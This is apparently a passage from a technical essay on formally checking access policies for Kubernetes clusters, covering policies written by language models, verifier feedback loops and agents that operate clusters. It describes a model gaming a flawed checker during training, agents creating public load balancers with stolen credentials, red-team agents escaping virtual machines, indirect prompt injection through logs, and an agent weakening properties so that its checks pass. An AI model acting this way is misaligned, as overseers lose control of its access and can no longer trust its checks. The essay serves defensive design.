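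The layers also have to fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as an administrator account that controls both, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. A checker can look for such accounts by calculating which accounts have effective permission to change each layer and comparing the two lists.

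OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The events of 19 July show why. With stolen credentials, agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account, which could have exposed internal systems to the internet. Let W be the workloads and the services that support them. The property is:

∀i ∈ W: ¬CanChange(i, S) ∧ ¬CanChange(i, C)

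In a Kubernetes cluster, CanChange has to cover editing existing network policies, creating new ones and relabeling pods. Permission to create a Service can be enough to obtain a public load balancer. CanChange also has to include the cloud provider's permissions for gateways, firewalls and private links, because the load balancers on 19 July were created with cloud credentials.

These properties describe a design, and OpenAI also plans to have its own models continuously attack the running environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an update published on 23 October, reported that the company's red-team agents had found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Engineers can add each new path to the checker's model as another possible connection, then rerun the proofs to see which other workloads could use it.

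## Policies written by language models, and agents that operate clusters

Companies can use language models to write access rules as well as to attack them, but a model's policy may look right and still grant access that nobody approved. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave 375 written requirements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and asked them to write a Cedar policy for each requirement in one attempt. More than 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only about a third passed every check on what they allowed.

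One requirement in their dataset lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company network. A natural draft puts the network exception in its own `permit` rule without the business-hours condition, so a manager on the company network can issue payments at midnight.

Models have similar trouble with Rego, the language of Gatekeeper's admission rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested policies generated from 372 access statements. A single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of them. A pipeline that extracted the parts of each statement before writing code raised this to 50.3%. With the single prompt, the model mishandled 62.5% of the statements that denied access. It often made denial the default but wrote no rule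 for the specific denial, so another rule could still allow the action. "Correct" here means that a policy compiled and passed style checks and tests, which is weaker than a proof about every request.

### Drafting against a verifier

A verifier can return a bad request to the model as a counterexample and ask for another draft. AutoCedar, a system from the same research group as RAISE, does this for Cedar, but it first settles what the policy should do. For each type of request, it calculates a floor L, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling U, the requests that it may allow. A draft P is wrong if either of these formulas has a solution:

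| Formula | What a solution means | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| P(r, s) ∧ ¬U(r, s) | The draft allows too much | Tighten |
| L(r, s) ∧ ¬P(r, s) | The draft allows too little | Loosen |

Without floors, a policy that denied everything would pass.

*AutoCedar* illustrates the process with an app for sharing music. The requirements are that band members may download any track, the producer may also download any track, and no one may download a track under embargo. A model writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence and a map of the requests that each sentence affects. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each piece. The reviewer has to decide, for example, whether "also" gives the producer a separate right or adds a condition for band members.

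A program then combines the approved pieces. The floors contain downloads by band members and by the producer, but only of tracks that are not under embargo. If the document lists every way to gain access, the ceiling is the union of the floors, so only one set of decisions can pass. If the list may be incomplete, the ceiling applies only the restrictions, and the policy may allow or deny requests that fall between the floors and the ceiling.

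The model writes the policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against every bound. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a draft, the compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The model would receive that request, the ceiling it violates and an instruction to tighten the policy, but the model cannot edit the bounds. Because a model can repeat a mistake it has already fixed, each new draft must pass all the checks. After 20 failed attempts, the system returns no policy.

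On CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that come with a schema and bounds, AutoCedar succeeded every time with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It needed fewer than three drafts on average and cost less than five cents per task. A test on 100 of the tasks varied what GPT-5.5 received:

| Information given to the model | Tasks passed | Average number of violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and written requirements | 85 | 15.58 |
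| Schema, requirements and bounds, with one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's own output | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with full repair instructions | 100 | 0.00 |

Giving the model the bounds in advance turned bad failures into near misses, but fixing the remaining errors required feedback. Zhou and colleagues also found that describing the failed checks, with counterexamples, raised a small trained model's success rate from 42.93% to 64%, whereas telling the model only that it had failed added two percentage points.

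In a harder test, AutoCedar was given no bounds and had to derive them from 200 written requirements. The researchers had separately compiled a reference policy for each requirement and kept it hidden. AutoCedar's policies matched the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. Three runs did not finish, and the other 19 policies were wrong even though they passed all of AutoCedar's checks.

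### Missing and mistaken properties

All 19 errors came from the bounds. In 17 cases, a floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so the verifier would have rejected the correct policy and accepted one that allowed too much. A policy can satisfy every written property and still be wrong if the properties are wrong or incomplete.

The bounds also seem to account for most of AutoCedar's advantage. *AutoCedar* notes that joining the floors gives a policy that passes any set of bounds the system itself calculates. For those requirements, a short program could replace the model's search, so the difficult part is working out what people want.

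Reviewers can easily miss some omissions. AutoCedar creates bounds only for actions that the requirements mention. If they never mention deleting a track, no check will reject a rule that lets fans delete one. The schema can also leave out a distinction. If it records only that a user is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the mistake.

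People make similar mistakes when they write policies themselves. The Kubernetes design document for file-based admission policies includes an example meant to forbid privileged pods. Like the earlier `no-privileged` example, it misses privileged init containers. It also reads the `privileged` field without first checking that the field exists. This causes an error for most ordinary pods, and the API server would reject them because the failure policy is `Fail`. Checking the policy against a ceiling would reveal that it misses init containers, and checking it against a floor would reveal that it rejects ordinary pods.

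Companies have several ways to look for a missing property, each of which catches different mistakes:

- People can review the properties. Short statements with examples are easier to judge than a finished policy, but reviewers may not think of an action that nobody wrote down. AutoCedar's researchers have not yet evaluated it with human reviewers. In a separate study, 14 people preferred its policies in 82 of 98 comparisons, which does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong bound.
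- A solver can compare the new policy with the old one. This reveals every change in access, but not a mistake that both policies share.
- A team can run recorded requests through the new policy. Real requests often include cases that nobody thought to specify, but a log has no examples of an attack that has not happened yet.
- A team can delete one rule at a time and rerun the checks. If every property still holds without a rule that changes some decisions, no property covers what that rule does. This cannot reveal a rule that the policy should have had from the start.

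The facts a policy uses can also be wrong. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype that controls which company documents AI agents receive. Software had attached the wrong role labels to files, so a sales agent received personnel and finance documents in most queries, even though every permission check passed. Despite its name, the prototype does not control access to a Kubernetes cluster, but a NetworkPolicy that selects pods by label would have the same problem if the labels were wrong.

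*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) counts a language model's correction to a configuration as successful only if it passes both schema validation and a check by a security tool. That is a sensible minimum, but if the tool checks only whether a NetworkPolicy exists, one that allows all traffic would count as a fix.

### Training against an imperfect checker

A checker's mistakes can do more damage if developers use its scores to train a model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this in small language models trained to explain access decisions. Each request had ten features, such as the tool and the requester's role, and the model had to identify which ones determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could calculate the right answers exactly. The researchers trained the models on scores from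 flawed checkers and used the exact answers to check what the models had learned.

One flawed checker tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite almost every feature. By the end of one run, the model scored 0.94 out of 1 on that checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. With exact scoring, two runs reached 0.84 and 0.91.

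A checker that looked only at whether the decision was right gave full marks almost immediately, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A checker whose outdated policy lacked one rule did little harm because it still ranked most explanations in the right order. The checker that ignored irrelevant features also did harm in all ten runs on a second implementation, but the harm was much smaller and was statistically clear in only seven.

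The researchers also converted 14 public policies into a form they could score exactly, including eight Gatekeeper rules on matters such as host networking and image tags. On the policies held out for testing, the model trained with the flawed checker still cited nearly everything, yet its combined score was the highest of any version, so an average would have hidden the problem. Training on the real policies gave too little signal to measure any damage, because most decisions depended on only one or two features and the model already did well.

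These models explained policies and did not write them, so the results are only indirect evidence about policy writing. A checker that tested only floors would create a shortcut there too, because a model could get a perfect score by allowing everything. Zhou and colleagues trained their models with both floors and ceilings, but AutoCedar generated the bounds for both training and grading. They acknowledge that the models may have learned AutoCedar's interpretation of ambiguous requirements.

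Policies written by a language model need checking even when the model is well trained. After training on 1,024 examples from one synthetic organization, one model still wrote incorrect policies for 13 of 256 new requirements.

### Agents with permissions in a cluster

Some companies also let AI agents read logs, restart services and change configurations. An attacker who controls one program can write instructions in its log, and an agent that reads the log may carry them out using its own permissions. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

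Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a reference architecture that assumes an attacker already controls the agent. The agent sends every action through a gateway, which checks both the operation and its arguments. Separate programs called tool servers then carry out the permitted operations. The controls covered in earlier sections limit what the agent can do:

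| Control | Proposed setting |
|---|---|
| RBAC | Roles limited to namespaces and mostly read-only, without access to secrets, tokens, role bindings or commands in pods |
| Admission | Rules tied to agents' service accounts that forbid deleting workloads or scaling them to zero |
| Sandboxes | A new sandbox for each session, under gVisor or Kata Containers, with no service account token |
| Egress | DNS, the gateway and one model service for agents; usually no external access for sandboxes |

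The sample configurations need work before anyone relies on them. The admission policy applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace, but agents have no network route to the API server. Tool servers make the changes using accounts in another namespace, so the policy doesn't cover them. If a solver checked whether a tool server could scale a production service to zero, it would find a permitted request. According to the written architecture, the rules should cover tool servers too, so the fix is to add their accounts to the policy. If a tool server impersonates the user who made the request, the policy also has to cover that user, because the admission check then receives the user's name instead of the tool server's.

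The RBAC settings could also let an intruder who controls a tool server assign a more powerful service account to a service's pods. To restart a service, a tool server normally needs permission to edit the service's Deployment object, and RBAC cannot limit that edit to one field. The sample admission policy does not prevent the intruder from changing the service account. A calculation of effective permissions would reveal this gap, and an admission rule that prevents such changes would address it.

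The egress check has to treat the gateway as a relay and include whatever the tool servers can reach. The sample DNS rule lets agents look up any name, so the DNS service is also a relay if it forwards lookups for names outside the cluster.

Podala Narasimha does not measure how well the architecture works. The evaluation consists of four imagined attacks or failures and a table that matches threats to controls. In one of the imagined scenarios, a log message tells the agent to scale a service to zero, and the gateway blocks the operation. The admission policy is supposed to stop the operation if the gateway fails, but the sample policy would not. One of the proposed experiments could have exposed this flaw by turning off the controls one at a time and testing whether the rest still prevent the harm.

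The architecture also leaves risks that access rules cannot remove. An agent may restart the wrong service if its permissions allow it. The agent has to send data to its model provider, so the egress rules cannot block that connection.

### One change from proposal to enforcement

Suppose Ana's company wants to tighten the admission policy for `training`. The current policy is Baseline plus an exception that lets any pod there add `IPC_LOCK` for high-speed networking. Under the new requirement, only pods using the service account `rdma-trainer` may add it. An agent drafts the change and submits it to the company's configuration repository.

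The old policy accepts a pod if it meets Baseline or if its only departure from Baseline is `IPC_LOCK`. The agent's draft accepts a pod if it meets Baseline or uses `rdma-trainer`.

**Compare the policies.** The solver looks for pods that only the draft accepts:

(b ∨ t) ∧ ¬(b ∨ l) = t ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬l

It returns a privileged pod that uses `rdma-trainer`. The draft exempts that account from all of Baseline, much as the finance manager's exception removed the limit on business hours. The agent changes the draft to b ∨ (l ∧ t), which accepts nothing that the old policy rejects. Of the pods that the old policy accepts, the new draft rejects only those that add `IPC_LOCK` under another account, as intended.

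The properties the company checks include that its normal training jobs can run, that no privileged pod can run in `training`, and that only the group `rdma-users` can run pods with `IPC_LOCK`. The last one fails because Ana, who is not in the group, can create a Job in `training` that uses `rdma-trainer`. Comparing the policies could not reveal this because the comparison covered the pods but not who could create them.

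The team moves the networking jobs to a new namespace, `rdma`, where RBAC lets only that group create workloads. The agent revises the policy so that t means "runs in `rdma`". The system then repeats the comparison and the property checks, because the earlier results no longer apply.

The company enforces the new policy in `rdma` before it grants anyone access, so no existing jobs there can break. In `training`, it keeps enforcing the old policy and sets the new one's binding to `Audit`, so the API server records each pod that the new policy would reject. After a week, the records show a checkpoint tool that adds `IPC_LOCK`, so the team moves the tool to `rdma`. The team also tests the new policy against pod specifications recorded over the past six months, in case another job runs only occasionally.

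Audit mode is less useful for a change that loosens a policy. The old policy would still block the newly permitted pods, so reviewers would have to judge the difference between the policies from the solver's results.

An administrator changes the binding in `training` to `Deny`, then removes the old policy. Finally, a test submits dry-run requests to every API server. The servers should reject a privileged pod in `rdma` and a pod with `IPC_LOCK` in `training`, and accept a normal networking job in `rdma`.

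### Who may change the properties

The people responsible for the cluster's security should approve changes to its properties, and the agent that proposes a policy should not have permission to edit them. Otherwise, it could make a failed check pass by weakening the property. It could do this without malicious intent, since an agent asked to make all the checks pass might treat a failing property as a mistake to correct. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline, for example, repairs its generated tests as well as its policies, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than passing tests that someone else wrote and controls.

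The restriction has to cover everything that could change the result of a check: the schema, the list of relays, the rules for calculating effective permissions and the program that runs the checks. It also has to cover indirect control. If a deployment program applies every change that someone merges into the repository, permission to merge is effectively permission to use the deployment program's account:

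```
acts_as(U, deployer) :- can_merge(U, config_repository).
```

The agent should therefore be able to propose a change but not merge it. Podala Narasimha recommends tying a person's approval to the exact operation and making it expire, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else. Mouzouni's design sends approvals through a channel the agent cannot read or write. The approver should also see the solver's comparison of the policies, because the agent's description of the change could be wrong.

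Administrators can use file-based policies to protect the admission policies stored in the cluster. Stored policies cannot protect each other, because Kubernetes exempts admission policies from their checks to keep administrators from locking themselves out. The project's example blocks edits and deletion for objects of the listed types that have a certain label. The list does not include MutatingAdmissionPolicy, so a company that uses these policies to assign sandboxes would need to add that type to protect them.

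Even if an agent cannot edit the properties, it may eventually produce a bad policy that passes them. If 20 drafts are all wrong and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). The company can reduce this risk by keeping some properties and recorded requests out of the feedback loop and testing the final draft against them. If that draft fails, a person should investigate before the agent tries again, because repeated feedback would make the hidden checks part of the loop.

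Agents can still suggest new properties or report ones that seem wrong, but each suggestion needs its own review because even an added property can make a cluster less safe. A new ceiling can only restrict which policies pass, but a new floor requires the policy to grant access. Most of AutoCedar's errors came from floors that required too much access.
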